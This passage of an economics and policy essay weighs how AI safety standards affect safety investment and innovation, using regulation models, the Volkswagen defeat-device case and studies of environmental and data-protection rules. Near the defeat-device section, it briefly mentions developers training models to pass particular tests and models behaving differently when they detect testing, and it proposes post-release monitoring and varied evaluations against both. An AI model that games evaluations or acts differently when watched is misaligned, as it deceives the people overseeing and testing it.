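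| 1.3 upstream and 2.6 downstream | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.51 | 3.51 |

In this example, a safety floor that applies only to the downstream company backfires if it is set between 1.5 and 2. Below 1.5, the model maker earns more by continuing to invest. Above 2, safety improves, but the downstream company earns nothing. At a floor of 2.6, the model maker does just enough safety work to keep the downstream company from abandoning the product.

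Laufer and colleagues proved that if costs are quadratic, as they are here, some floors backfire under any fixed revenue split that gives both companies a share. The range of floors that backfire is narrower when the downstream company gets more of the revenue. If the model maker's share in the example falls to a quarter, only floors between 1.75 and 2 backfire. The effect also appeared when they added the product's performance as a second dimension. In one such example with three downstream companies, a floor that applied only to those companies made two of the three products less safe and reduced total safety.

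A minimum safety standard is harmful only if it is below the level of safety the companies would reach without it. Such a standard wouldn't affect a developer working alone, but with two companies it can do harm, because it guarantees the model maker that someone else will do the safety work.

The remedy is to regulate both companies. Floors of 1.3 upstream and 2.6 downstream raise safety to 2.6 and each company's payoff from 3 to 3.51. The companies wouldn't reach these levels on their own, because each pays the full cost of its safety work but gets only half the resulting revenue. A promise to each other to do more wouldn't hold, because once the model maker has added 1.3, the downstream company earns more by adding only 1 than by keeping its promise. The legal floors make the promise enforceable, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation.

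In the example, both companies would do best with floors of 2 upstream and 4 downstream, which give each a payoff of 4. They would still prefer stricter floors, up to 3 upstream and 6 downstream, to no regulation.

These gains depend on customers paying more for safety. A hospital may pay more for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes about doses, but few customers will pay more for a model because it is less useful to terrorists. If revenue doesn't rise with safety, a floor only adds to both companies' costs, and neither has a reason to ask for one.

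The EU's AI Act puts duties on both levels, covering general-purpose models and high-risk systems built for particular uses. California's SB 53 covers only frontier developers. In the example, a floor on the model maker alone raises safety to 2.3, less than the two floors together do, and leaves the model maker slightly worse off.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one provider and several competing downstream companies, and finds that requiring a minimum level of safety from either never lowers total safety. The downstream companies could be travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. When a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the damage to its reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such accidents, for example by collecting more training data.

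Much of the difference comes from when the companies negotiate. Laufer and colleagues assume the companies agree on how to split the revenue before either invests in safety, so the model maker keeps its share even if it then does nothing. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards. If it has done little safety work, its customers will pay less for access because they know they will have to do more themselves.

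Changing the timing alone removes the backfiring in the example. Suppose the companies negotiate a fixed fee after the model maker has invested, and split what is left equally. Without regulation, the model maker still adds 1. The downstream company now adds 2 because it keeps all the extra revenue from its own work, so safety reaches 3. The model maker receives a fee of 4 and earns 3 after its costs.

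If the regulator then sets a downstream floor of 2.4, the model maker could again try investing nothing. Its customer would have to spend 5.76 of its 9.6 in revenue to reach the floor alone. That would leave 3.84 to share, so the model maker's fee would be 1.92, less than it earns by continuing to invest.

Tsoy says the results differ because Laufer and colleagues assume quadratic costs and don't directly model downstream competition and bargaining. Laufer and colleagues do include bargaining, but they place it before the investment. The more realistic order depends on the deal. Buying access to a finished model at a published price is closer to Tsoy's assumption that investment comes first, while a long-term partnership signed before the next model exists is closer to Laufer and colleagues' assumption. A provider with customers in many industries also has less reason to cut its safety work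 when a regulator sets a minimum standard for only one of them.

In Tsoy's model, strict floors also reduce profits, so downstream companies may refuse to use the AI model, or the provider may leave the market. But moderate floors can raise the industry's total profit, because the provider tends to invest too little when its customers get much of the benefit.

Downstream companies can also free-ride on the provider. When the regulator makes the provider do more safety work, downstream companies do less. The total stays the same as long as they still do some, so a rule for the provider raises the total only if it is strict enough that downstream companies stop entirely. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement, so these results apply better to everyday errors than to the dangers that frontier standards mostly address.

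### When fooling the test is cheaper

Companies don't always obey the rules. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that about 480,000 Volkswagen and Audi diesel cars contained "defeat devices", software that made the cars appear clean during official tests and switched off some of the emission controls on the road.

*Regulatory Compliance in the Automobile Industry* (Guo, Parlane and Ryan, 2025) models the choice between cheating and finding a cheaper way to comply. In the model, two car makers decide how much to spend on research, learn whether it has succeeded, and then decide whether to activate a defeat device. If the regulator finds the device, the company pays a penalty and still has to comply.

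In the simplest version, a company compares the expected penalty for cheating with the compliance cost it expects to avoid. If q is the probability that the regulator detects the device, F is the penalty and C is the cost of complying, the company cheats when qF is less than (1 − q)C.

Suppose compliance costs 2 if the research succeeds and 8 if it fails, and the regulator detects half of all devices.

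| Penalty | When the company cheats | What successful research is worth to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always | 3 |
| 4 | Only if the research fails | 4 |
| 8 or more | Never | 6 |

An honest company saves 6 when its research succeeds. A company that always cheats saves 6 only when the regulator catches it, which happens half the time, so successful research is worth an average of 3 to it. The prospect of cheating therefore reduces spending on research even before anyone has cheated.

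The penalty needed to prevent cheating rises steeply as detection gets worse. When a company's research has failed, keeping it honest takes a penalty of 32 if the regulator detects a fifth of devices, but only about 0.9 if it detects nine tenths. By the same rule, a $1 million fine, the maximum per violation under SB 53, would deter cheating at a 50 percent detection rate only if compliance cost no more than $1 million. Damage to a company's reputation also counts as part of the penalty, and for a well-known developer it could matter more than the fine.

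Raising the standard without improving enforcement weakens the incentive to improve safety. If a stricter standard raised the cost of complying after failed research from 8 to 16, a penalty that used to deter the company from cheating would no longer do so. A regulator that plans to raise the standard should therefore first check whether it can detect cheating.

Tougher enforcement doesn't always increase research. Guo and colleagues also considered innovations that make each car cheaper to produce. If enforcement is moderate and both companies' research fails, each company cheats some of the time, and risks being undercut by a rival that cheats without being caught. Tougher enforcement makes the rival cheat less, so failure does less harm, and both companies may spend less on research. This happens only in a middle range of enforcement, above which the cheating stops.

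Voluntary promises of honesty don't solve the problem either, and an accord without penalties has the same weakness. In Guo and colleagues' simulations, each company did better by keeping the option to cheat, whatever its rival did. When enforcement was fairly strong, both would have earned more if they had both given up that option, but neither would do so alone.

AI developers could cheat by training a model to pass particular tests. A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, even if its developer never intended this. After the scandal in the car industry, the EU made it mandatory to test cars on the road. For AI, the closest equivalents are monitoring models after release and giving evaluators enough access to vary their tests without warning. These measures raise the chance of detecting either problem and make research into safer techniques more valuable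 to the developer.

### Inspectors who profit from carelessness

Governments could hire private inspectors to do some of this work, since public offices often lack the staff. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, goes further. It proposes that governments set safety goals and license private regulators, and that developers be required to buy the services of one of them. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways of checking AI systems. California's SB 813, as introduced, had a similar structure, but certification would have been voluntary.

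How well this works depends on how the government pays the private regulators. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two payment schemes using evolutionary game theory, in which participants gradually switch to the strategies that earn the most. Under a "bounty" incentive, the government pays a private regulator only for catching unsafe behaviour. Under a "vigilant" incentive, the government pays unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

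Paying inspectors a bounty for each violation they catch can discourage careful inspection. Suppose careful testing costs an inspector 2 and catches every violation, while careless testing costs nothing and catches one in five. Suppose also that developers can see how careful their inspector is, so they behave safely with a careful one and cut corners with a careless one. With a bounty of 10, a careful inspector catches no violations and loses 2, while a careless one earns 2 on average. Inspectors therefore have a reason to become careless and none to develop better tests.

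Suppose the vigilant scheme pays each inspector 10 but takes the payment back if the government discovers a violation the inspector missed. The careful inspector earns 10 − 2 = 8. The careless inspector misses four violations in five. If the government discovers half of these, the careless inspector loses its payment 40 percent of the time and earns 6 on average, so careful inspection now pays better. Bova and colleagues likewise recommended vigilant incentives and warned that a government could easily choose bounties by mistake.

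The vigilant scheme keeps this advantage only if the government can discover missed violations on its own, for example through incident reports or spot checks. In the example, it has to find at least a quarter of them, or careless inspection pays better again. Developers also have to know how careful their inspector is. Otherwise they would behave the same way with every inspector, and a bounty would reward careful testing at least as well as the vigilant scheme does. In practice they would usually know, because they see which tests an inspector runs and how much access it asks for.

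If developers choose their own inspector, a careless inspector may also attract more customers. In the example, carelessness would be profitable even under the vigilant scheme if it brought in extra business worth more than 2. A government could respond by assigning inspectors to developers, or by withdrawing the licence of an inspector that misses too much. But assigning inspectors would remove some of the competition that regulatory markets rely on to produce better tests.

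### Paying for safety

Governments can also reward developers directly, for example by offering a tax credit for safety research or by preferring safer products when they buy AI.

A reward can offset the ratchet effect. If the inventor loses 1 by revealing its technique, a payment of 1.5 leaves it 0.5 ahead and gives it a reason to show the technique to the regulator, which can then require everyone to use it. Puller suggested that publicly funded research may be justified where a monopolist has a reason to suppress innovation.

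Tsoy found that subsidies raise both safety and profits, while higher fines for accidents raise safety but reduce profits. Subsidising the downstream companies' safety work raises total safety if they are still doing some, but if the provider is doing all of it, the subsidy should go to the provider.

With a tax credit for safety research, taxpayers may pay for much research that would have happened anyway. Suppose developers would spend $100 million on safety research without help, and a 20 percent credit raises this to $120 million. The credit costs the government $24 million, which is more than the $20 million of extra research it gets. A credit only for spending above the previous year's level would cost less, but it would give developers a reason to spend less this year so that they can claim more later. A developer with no taxable profit gets nothing from an ordinary credit unless the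 government pays it out in cash.

Developers would also be tempted to describe ordinary product work as safety research. The distinction is often unclear, as with methods for drawing out a model's hidden abilities. The government could pay for results instead, but then developers would have a reason to cheat on the test used to award the money.

With procurement, the government at least gets a product for its money. Suppose a contract would bring a developer a profit of 50 before safety costs, and meeting its safety requirement costs 30. Only one developer is likely to try, because if two had equal chances of winning, each would expect 25, less than the 30 it would spend on safety. More developers may find it worthwhile if the government buys from everyone who qualifies, but the government then has to offer much more business. A single winner may be enough if the government mainly wants to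 prove that a technique works before requiring it of everyone.

Rewards are least useful for the most reluctant developers, which can turn them down. If one careless developer can cause a disaster, the government still needs a binding minimum standard for that developer, however much it pays the others.

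## What do statistical studies find about regulation and innovation?

Economic models can show how a strict standard might encourage or discourage innovation, but not which happens more often. Economists have tried to measure this mainly in environmental policy, where governments have regulated thousands of companies for decades. They tend to find that companies under strict rules invent more of the techniques the rules call for, but rarely that the rules make companies more productive. Hardly any of this research covers AI, and little of it covers rules that companies helped negotiate.

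### The Porter hypothesis

Much of the research tests a claim that the Harvard economist Michael Porter made in 1991 and developed with Claas van der Linde in 1995. They argued that strict environmental rules can lead companies to innovate, and that the savings can outweigh the cost of complying. Pollution is often wasted material. For example, a factory that lets solvent escape up its chimney has paid for that solvent, and a limit on fumes may lead its engineers to find a way to reuse it. Busy managers may never have looked for such savings. Porter and van der Linde thought this would happen only if governments designed the rules well, by setting a result instead of prescribing a technique and by giving companies time to adapt.

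Researchers now test three versions of the hypothesis. The weak version is that well-designed strict regulation induces innovation, and the narrow version is that flexible rules do so best. According to the strong version, the gains can exceed the cost of compliance. In an example with invented numbers, a company would have to spend 10 to meet a rule with existing technology:

| What happens | Research | Cost of complying | Other savings | Net cost to the company |
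|---|---|---|---|---|
| No innovation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Only the weak version holds | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| The strong version holds | 2 | 5 | 9 | −2 |

Economists objected that the case in the last row should rarely occur. A company that cared about profit would already have spent 7 to save 9 without any rule. A regulator is also unlikely to spot an opportunity that the company has missed.

The objection is strong, but it assumes that managers notice every opportunity and that the company keeps the benefits. Research that costs 6 might be worth 5 to the inventor and another 5 to a rival that copies it. The industry would gain, but the inventor would lose 1, so it doesn't do the research. And a manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit may turn down a project that pays off in four years.

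The weak version applies even to companies that were already efficient, because a company that faces a bill of 10 to comply has a reason to look for a cheaper way. It is also more relevant to AI, because a filter that blocks weapons instructions doesn't recover anything comparable to wasted solvent.

### Pooling the studies

The meta-analysis *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 58 papers from around the world on regulation and green innovation, meaning new techniques that reduce environmental harm. Overall, regulation had a positive effect, but the results varied with the type of country and the level studied, such as single companies or whole regions.

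Zhang and colleagues concluded that their results also support the narrow version, but another of their findings seems to conflict with this. "Command and control" regulation, where the government sets binding limits or prescribes techniques, drove innovation most consistently and effectively. If flexibility mattered most, voluntary regulation should have done best, because it was the most flexible type. Whether rules are binding may matter more, in which case an accord without penalties would be less likely to spur innovation. The categories are broad, though, and a binding limit can still leave companies free to choose their method.

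*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) compiles over 2,000 estimates, from 103 publications, of how environmental regulation affects the productivity or competitiveness of companies and countries. The most common result was statistically insignificant, meaning researchers couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. Positive effects were more likely in studies of states, regions or countries than in studies of single facilities, companies or industries.

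Both meta-analyses can be right, because innovation and productivity are different outcomes. The company in the second row of the table invented something because of the rule, which counts as a success in the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled. But it is also 7 worse off, which counts against regulation in the studies that Cohen and Tubb pooled. A company might also move engineers from its ordinary products to compliance, so that its green patents increase while its other inventions decline.

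The more favourable results for whole countries don't mean that a typical company gains. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, points out that companies unable to cope with a new rule may close, and that production may shift to more productive ones. Suppose three factories of equal size make 4, 7 and 10 units per worker, an average of 7. A rule lowers each factory's output by 1 unit per worker, and the weakest closes. If the other two remain equal in size, the average rises to 7.5, even though both are less productive than before. Cohen and Tubb consider their results consistent with the strong version at the level of countries, but closures like this could produce the same pattern without any innovation.

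Lah and Kotnik (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Porter hypothesis*, reviewed the 84 most cited papers on the hypothesis from 2016 to 2022. Researchers had tested and confirmed the weak version most often, and had rejected the strong and narrow versions far more often. This agrees with the two meta-analyses, except on the narrow version. But striking results are easier to publish and more likely to be cited, so counting confirmations in highly cited papers probably makes the hypothesis look better than it is. Lah and Kotnik also found no agreement on how to measure innovation or productivity. The OECD calls the evidence inconclusive so far.

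Pooling studies can't remove a flaw they share. If inventive countries tend to adopt strict rules, every study that compares countries will overstate the effect of the rules, and so will the average of those studies.

### Comparisons that come closer to cause and effect

To avoid this problem, a researcher needs a case where a rule became stricter for some companies but not others, for reasons unrelated to how inventive they were. Gessner found one in the aftermath of the Volkswagen scandal (*Environmental Regulation in the Car Industry and Technological Change Among Suppliers*, 2026).

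The EU limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars that each manufacturer sells. The target was 130 grams per kilometre in 2015 and 95 grams in 2020. Diesel cars emitted less carbon dioxide than other cars on average, so many manufacturers relied on them to comply. After the scandal, diesel's market share fell from more than 50 percent in 2014 to 34 percent in 2019, which left manufacturers that had relied on diesel further from meeting the same target. In the terms used earlier, the required level s stayed the same, but x_i, the level the manufacturer would have reached without the rule, fell.

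Gessner compared parts suppliers by how closely they were tied, before 2015, to manufacturers that relied on diesel. When the standard tightened by one percentage point (roughly one gram per kilometre) for a supplier's customers, the supplier applied for 12.6 percent more patents on clean car technology the following year. For the average supplier, this meant about 1.5 extra patents a year. Patents on ordinary combustion engines didn't clearly change.

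This is good evidence for the weak version, although it assumes the suppliers' earlier ties to diesel were as good as random. Gessner ruled out several other explanations, such as damage to suppliers' finances from the scandal and changes in fuel prices. It is harder to rule out that suppliers closely tied to diesel saw their main product dying and would have moved into electric cars anyway.

The increase came from suppliers that already had relevant expertise. Manufacturers under more pressure were also more likely to start buying from such suppliers. Similarly, a strict rule for frontier AI developers might lead to inventions at specialist testing or security firms. Researchers who counted only the developers' own inventions would miss these. But the specialist firms would have to exist already, and developers told the drafters of the EU Code that there were too few mature evaluators.

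Evidence on the narrow version is much weaker. Herzer (2025), in *Environmental Policy and Environmental R&D in the Private Sector*, compared taxes and tradable permits with emission limits and standards. A company that pays a tax on emissions saves money with every further cut, but it gains nothing from going beyond a standard it has already met. Herzer compared private spending on environmental research in 14 countries with an OECD index that rates the strictness of each type of policy from 0 to 6. A one-point increase for taxes and permits was associated with about 38 percent more research spending. For standards, the estimate was close to zero, with a margin of error from roughly 14 percent less spending to 7 percent more.

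The data include only 176 observations between 1990 and 2015, with as few as one for some countries, and omit the United States, Germany and Japan. Herzer's result also conflicts with most of the five earlier studies he reviewed. Three of them found that stricter standards were associated with more green patents, while stricter market-based policies were associated with no increase, or even a decrease. Herzer attributes the conflict to an older version of the index, which grouped government research grants with standards, and clean energy subsidies with taxes. His explanation is plausible, but the question is far from settled.

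Even if Herzer is right, AI risk is hard to tax, so governments mostly have to choose between kinds of standard. One of the five earlier studies, by Paul Lanoie and colleagues in 2011, compared these using a survey of managers. Companies were more likely to have a budget for environmental research if they considered performance standards important to their business, but not if they considered technology-based standards important. This fits Porter and van der Linde's advice to let companies choose how to meet a standard, though the finding relies on managers' impressions and doesn't account for the size of the budget.

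### When rules are only a burden

Some regulation raises companies' costs without requiring them to invent anything. In France, a company with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with a minimum budget, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The impact of regulation on innovation*, used this threshold to measure how much such costs reduce innovation.

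The share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees, the size at which a batch of new duties begins. Companies just below that size could differ from others in many ways, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at what happened when demand grew in the foreign markets a company already sold to. Companies usually responded by innovating more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. They seemed reluctant to grow and take on the new duties.

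Aghion and colleagues fitted a model to these patterns and estimated that the rules act like a tax of about 2.6 percent on profits, reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent, and lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. These economy-wide estimates depend on the model much more than the drop near the threshold does.

The French labour rules deterred small improvements but not breakthroughs. A company won't pursue an improvement that would take it over the threshold if the extra profit is less than the cost of crossing, but it will still pursue an invention worth much more than that cost. This suggests that a similar threshold in AI would do little harm to the largest frontier developers, which are far above California's revenue threshold of $500 million and have a lot to gain from a breakthrough. It could matter more to a company with revenue of $450 million. But French labour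 law doesn't reward anyone for developing a safer technique, so these results don't show how a safety standard would affect research on safety.

### Evidence from data protection

The closest large precedent in software is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) follows 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concludes that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and reduced the number of new ones by 47 percent. The number of new apps that became popular fell by nearly as much, so the law also deterred apps that people would have used.

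Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had probably removed many of the apps itself. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, and it was improving its filters against copies and low-quality apps. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store lost only about 3 percent of its apps between the second and third quarters of that year.

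Apple's store is an imperfect comparison, however. The GDPR applied there too, so it isn't a market without the law. Apple also charged developers $99 a year, which had already removed many of the kind of neglected apps that a new compliance cost would drive out. The Oxford researchers have made it very doubtful that the GDPR removed a third of all apps, but nobody can calculate the figure without data from Google on which apps it deleted.

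The law probably had some effect. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers, and one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs. One in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business, so it may understate the effect.

In *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation*, Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2023) looked beyond apps, using a survey of German companies from 2011 to 2020. They compared companies whose managers said data protection rules had affected their innovation with similar companies whose managers said the rules hadn't. Total innovation didn't change significantly. But the share of sales from improved versions of existing products rose by 1.8 percentage points, while the share from radically new products fell by 0.9 points.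 Blind and colleagues think the law forced companies to organise their data better, which helped them improve existing products but left them with fewer resources for new ones.

ZEW's *How Stricter Data Protection Regulations Impact Innovation in Firms* relies on managers to judge the GDPR's effects correctly. It reports that 40 percent of German companies said the law had affected their innovation activities. A manager whose new product failed might blame the GDPR, which would make the law look more harmful to radical innovation than it was.

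The German shift towards small improvements is the opposite of what happened near the French threshold. This may be because a fixed cost of growing discourages small improvements, while a compliance project occupies engineers who would otherwise have worked on something new. For companies that are already large, AI safety standards mostly create compliance work, so the German result is probably the better guide to their effects.

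These results don't show whether the GDPR led to better privacy technology, because Blind and colleagues measured sales of new products of every kind and Janßen and colleagues counted apps. A study of start-ups cited by Blind and colleagues found that the law encouraged both privacy innovation and demand for products such as encryption and compliance software. A privacy law could therefore lead to fewer new apps but more new ways to protect data.

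### What the data leave out

Patents are the most common measure of innovation in this research, but as Herzer points out, companies can't patent every invention and don't patent every one they could. National totals also include patents from public laboratories, which don't have to comply with the rules. Herzer used research spending instead, but that measures effort rather than results. Both measures would be worse in AI, because developers often publish new safety methods as research papers or keep them secret, and spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on better products.

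Innovation can also affect regulation. A government may find it easier to pass a strict rule when companies are already investing in the technology, so the rule can appear to cause inventions that would have happened without it. Aghion and colleagues note a possible bias in the opposite direction, because more innovative countries may be less likely to adopt heavy labour rules, which would make the rules look more harmful to innovation than they are.

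Negotiation probably makes the first of these biases worse, because a company is more willing to accept a requirement that its engineers have nearly worked out how to meet. If a developer has almost finished a new safeguard, agrees to a standard that requires it and launches it a year later, a researcher would see a strict standard followed by a new technique, even though the standard didn't cause the technique.

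Studies can also miss a real effect because companies may start inventing as soon as they expect a rule. The EU announces its car emission targets at least five years before they become binding, and it passed the GDPR two years before the law took effect. If companies respond that early, a study that compares the years before and after a rule took effect will count some of their inventions in the "before" period. During negotiations, companies may start even earlier, and may innovate in response to a threatened rule that is never adopted. A study that looks only at rules in force will miss that innovation.

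Researchers rarely separate negotiated rules from imposed ones. Zhang and colleagues have a category for voluntary regulation, but companies may have negotiated a voluntary scheme, written it alone or been offered it by a government. The car standard, the French labour rules and the GDPR are binding laws. Companies lobbied over them, but their consent wasn't required. The effects of these laws are a better guide to what the EU's AI Act might do than to the effects of the White House accord.

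### Does the evidence carry over to AI?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that regulation spurs innovation. He rejects what he calls the "low drag assumption", the belief that safety rules slow AI development enough to matter in a race between countries. He calls environmental regulation "perhaps the strongest counterevidence", citing a meta-analysis of 58 international studies that he says confirms it consistently drives innovation.

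His footnote cites Cohen and Tubb, but the number 58 matches the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues. Cohen and Tubb pooled 103 publications on productivity and competitiveness, and most often found no significant effect. Zhang and colleagues found a positive effect on innovation, but only on average, and they set out partly to explain why earlier studies had produced mixed results.

The mix-up matters because Abiri needs evidence about the speed of AI development in general. Green innovation corresponds to safety innovation, and a rule could double the number of new safeguards while delaying every new model by a year. Evidence on productivity is closer to what he needs. If Cohen and Tubb's results carry over to AI, they support the more modest claim that the drag from regulation is often too small to detect. That is still useful evidence against the assumption that all regulation is crippling.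 But noisy data can hide a real effect, and a delay of even a few months could matter to a company racing its rivals.

Abiri's other evidence is mostly weaker. He cites the British financial regulator's "sandbox", where companies test new products under supervision, and reports that participants raised 15 percent more funding. Investors may value the regulator's attention, but the increase shows the benefit of a regulator's help more than the effect of a strict requirement. He also cites IBM's report that data standards cut its time for clearing data by more than half, but this is a company's account of its own programme. He presents another survey as early evidence from AI regulation, but the 57 percent of institutional investors who named regulatory clarity as the main catalyst for growth were talking about the market for digital assets. His figures on American drug approvals show that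 the median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. This shows that a regulator can work faster, but not that companies innovate more with a review than without one.

His argument that the design of a rule matters more than whether there is one is more convincing. His best evidence comes from China, which requires a security assessment before a company can offer a generative AI model to the public. Baidu waited about six months for its chatbot's assessment, but most leading Chinese models passed within weeks once the paperwork was standardised. Neither figure shows whether the assessments led anyone to invent a better safeguard.

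How well the older evidence applies to AI also depends on the type of standard. The suppliers in Gessner's study knew that their customers needed fewer grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, and could prove that a new part helped. The EU Code's testable security goal is the AI requirement most like this. Process standards such as California's SB 53 are more like the GDPR, which requires companies to document and justify how they use data. If the German results are a guide, a law like SB 53 will change which products companies work on more than how much they innovate.

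## When have strict standards produced new technology in other industries?

Individual cases can show details that statistical averages hide, such as what companies called impossible and what they built a few years later. Of the five standards compared here, governments imposed three, on car exhaust, electric cars and sulphur from power stations. The other two, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and carbon dioxide from European cars, were negotiated. Two of the imposed standards and one of the negotiated ones missed their original targets, so whether companies agreed to a standard can't fully explain whether it met its target.

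### The Clean Air Act and the catalytic converter

American carmakers did little about exhaust fumes until governments forced them to. In 1961 they voluntarily fitted cars sold in California with a device that reduced leaks from the engine's crankcase, but they didn't actively develop further controls. Hart (2018) recounts in *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation* that the US government sued the three big Detroit companies in 1969 for colluding to suppress emission controls.

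In 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel by 1975, and 90 percent less nitrogen oxide by 1976. No carmaker had a system that could do this. A company risked a penalty of up to $10,000 for each noncompliant car it sold, more than most new cars cost. Lee Iacocca and other car executives warned that the requirement "could prevent continued production of automobiles" (quoted in Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007, *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*).

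Carmakers responded mainly with the catalytic converter, a container in the exhaust system coated with metals such as platinum. On the metal's surface, carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Most carmakers fitted these converters from 1975. Nitrogen oxides were harder to remove because the catalyst has to take oxygen away from them. A "three-way" catalyst treats all three pollutants at once, but only if the engine burns almost exactly the right mixture of air and fuel. Carmakers therefore had to add a sensor and an electronic control that constantly corrects the mixture, and they introduced these systems widely in 1981.

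By then the deadlines had slipped by five or six years. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* explains that the law let the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the standards for one year if carmakers couldn't meet them. The agency held hearings between 1972 and 1975 and set interim limits. In 1977 Congress postponed the full limits to 1980 and 1981. It also relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides, the hardest pollutant to control, from 0.4 to 1.0 gram per mile, which lowered the required cut from 90 percent to about 75 percent. Carmakers still had to find a way to meet the new limits.

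The EPA later estimated that a 90 percent cut added about $746 to the cost of a car. By around 2000, new cars removed more than 95 percent of all three pollutants. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* describes today's cars as 99 percent cleaner than those of 1970.

Lee and colleagues counted 2,098 successful patent applications that companies filed for emission controls between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose steeply in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade, and stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s, when stricter limits were again approaching. In 1970–73 and 1990–93, higher compliance costs were associated with more patents among both carmakers and suppliers. In 1978–81 the link was weakly negative. Companies seem to have done much of their inventing soon after Congress set the targets, and the later delays may have made the work less urgent.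 But the study measures strictness by the estimated cost of cars' emission-control devices, which depends partly on what engineers had already invented.

The same carmakers faced another technology-forcing rule in the same years and delayed complying for much longer. In 1970 the federal road safety agency required new cars to protect people in the front seats automatically, in practice with airbags, by July 1973. The United States didn't require airbags in every new car until the late 1990s. Gerard and Lave (2007) compare the two rules in *Experiments in technology forcing* and argue that how a government implements such a rule strongly affects the technology. In earlier work they pointed out that the safety agency could postpone its own deadline, whereas the EPA had to rely on Congress for delays. The safety valve Vinsel describes is a partial exception, since it let the EPA grant a one-year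 suspension, but that was worth much less to a carmaker than an open-ended one.

Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, object that this explanation assumes carmakers had suitable technology for both rules in time. Carmakers had introduced airbags by 1973 and catalysts by 1975, but first versions can have serious faults. Both explanations may be right, since a regulator free to postpone a deadline can more easily justify doing so when the device doesn't work well.

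### California's zero-emission vehicle mandate

In 1990, California's Air Resources Board set a more ambitious standard, requiring carmakers to sell cars that produced no exhaust. Collantes's *The California Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate* lists the original quotas for large carmakers: 2 percent of their new cars in the state from 1998, 5 percent from 2001 and 10 percent from 2003. A company that fell short would owe $5,000 for each missing car. Carmakers and oil companies campaigned against the mandate.

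Formally, this was a performance standard, because the board didn't say how a car should reach zero emissions. Vergis and Mehta, in *Technology Innovation and Policy*, point out that only batteries could meet it at the time. The mandate therefore worked much like a design standard for a technology that wasn't ready. General Motors had a well-publicised electric prototype, but a prototype is weak evidence of what a car will cost or how long its battery will last.

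In 1995 a panel of experts advised the board that the batteries available by 1998 wouldn't give drivers the range and performance they wanted, and that better ones, including lithium-ion, were about 15 years away. They were nearly right about lithium-ion, as Nissan began selling a mass-market electric car with such a battery at the end of 2010. The board dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002 and kept the 10 percent quota for 2003. In November 1998 it weakened that quota too, by letting very clean cars with some exhaust earn partial credit towards it (Salon, Sperling and Friedman, 1999, *California’s Partial ZEV Credits And LEV II Program*). After carmakers sued, the board rewrote the rule again in 2003.

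Hart concludes that the mandate led to a decade of lobbying and litigation but not much development of new vehicles. Vergis and Mehta, however, report that American patents on electric vehicles were falling by about one a year before 1991, then rose by an average of 20 a year from 1992 to 1998. They also report that funding for government programmes that supported electric and hybrid technology grew from $18 million in 1990 to $100 million in 2000. Both accounts can be true if the mandate encouraged research but led to few cars that people could buy.

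Some of that research went into hybrids, which combine a petrol engine with an electric motor, and the revised rule let carmakers use them to meet much of their obligation. How much credit California deserves for hybrids is hard to say. Toyota launched the Prius in Japan in 1997, and Vergis and Mehta cite research that attributes its persistence to the company's leadership, Japanese government support and worries about energy. France also planned at the time to put 100,000 electric cars on the road.

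According to PPIC, a Californian policy institute, the state's zero-emission vehicle programme had helped bring thousands of extremely clean cars onto its roads by 2007, though by very different means than its creators intended. The institute also warned that repeated changes to the programme sent businesses uncertain signals about demand, which may have slowed innovation. A supplier that had built a battery factory for the 1998 quota, for example, would have lost its guaranteed market two years before the deadline. *Learning from California's Zero-Emission Vehicle Program* (Bedsworth and Taylor, 2007) suggests that a programme might work better if it left the choice of technology open and also rewarded large improvements in petrol engines.

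About a quarter of new cars sold in California in 2023 were plug-ins, twenty years after the original deadline for reaching 10 percent. Batteries had become much cheaper, partly because of laptops, phones and Chinese subsidies, and buyers had also received subsidies. Legal Planet's *How Much Credit Can California Take for the Electric Vehicle Revolution* (2023) reports that the state auditor criticised the board in 2021 for not doing enough to measure what each of its programmes achieved. The mandate may have kept carmakers interested in electric cars when few were selling, but nobody has shown how much later the cars would have come without it.

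### Scrubbers under mandates and permits

A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide from a power station's smoke, usually by spraying the smoke with a mixture of water and limestone. A London power station had used one in 1926, but in 1971 only three commercial units were running at American power plants.

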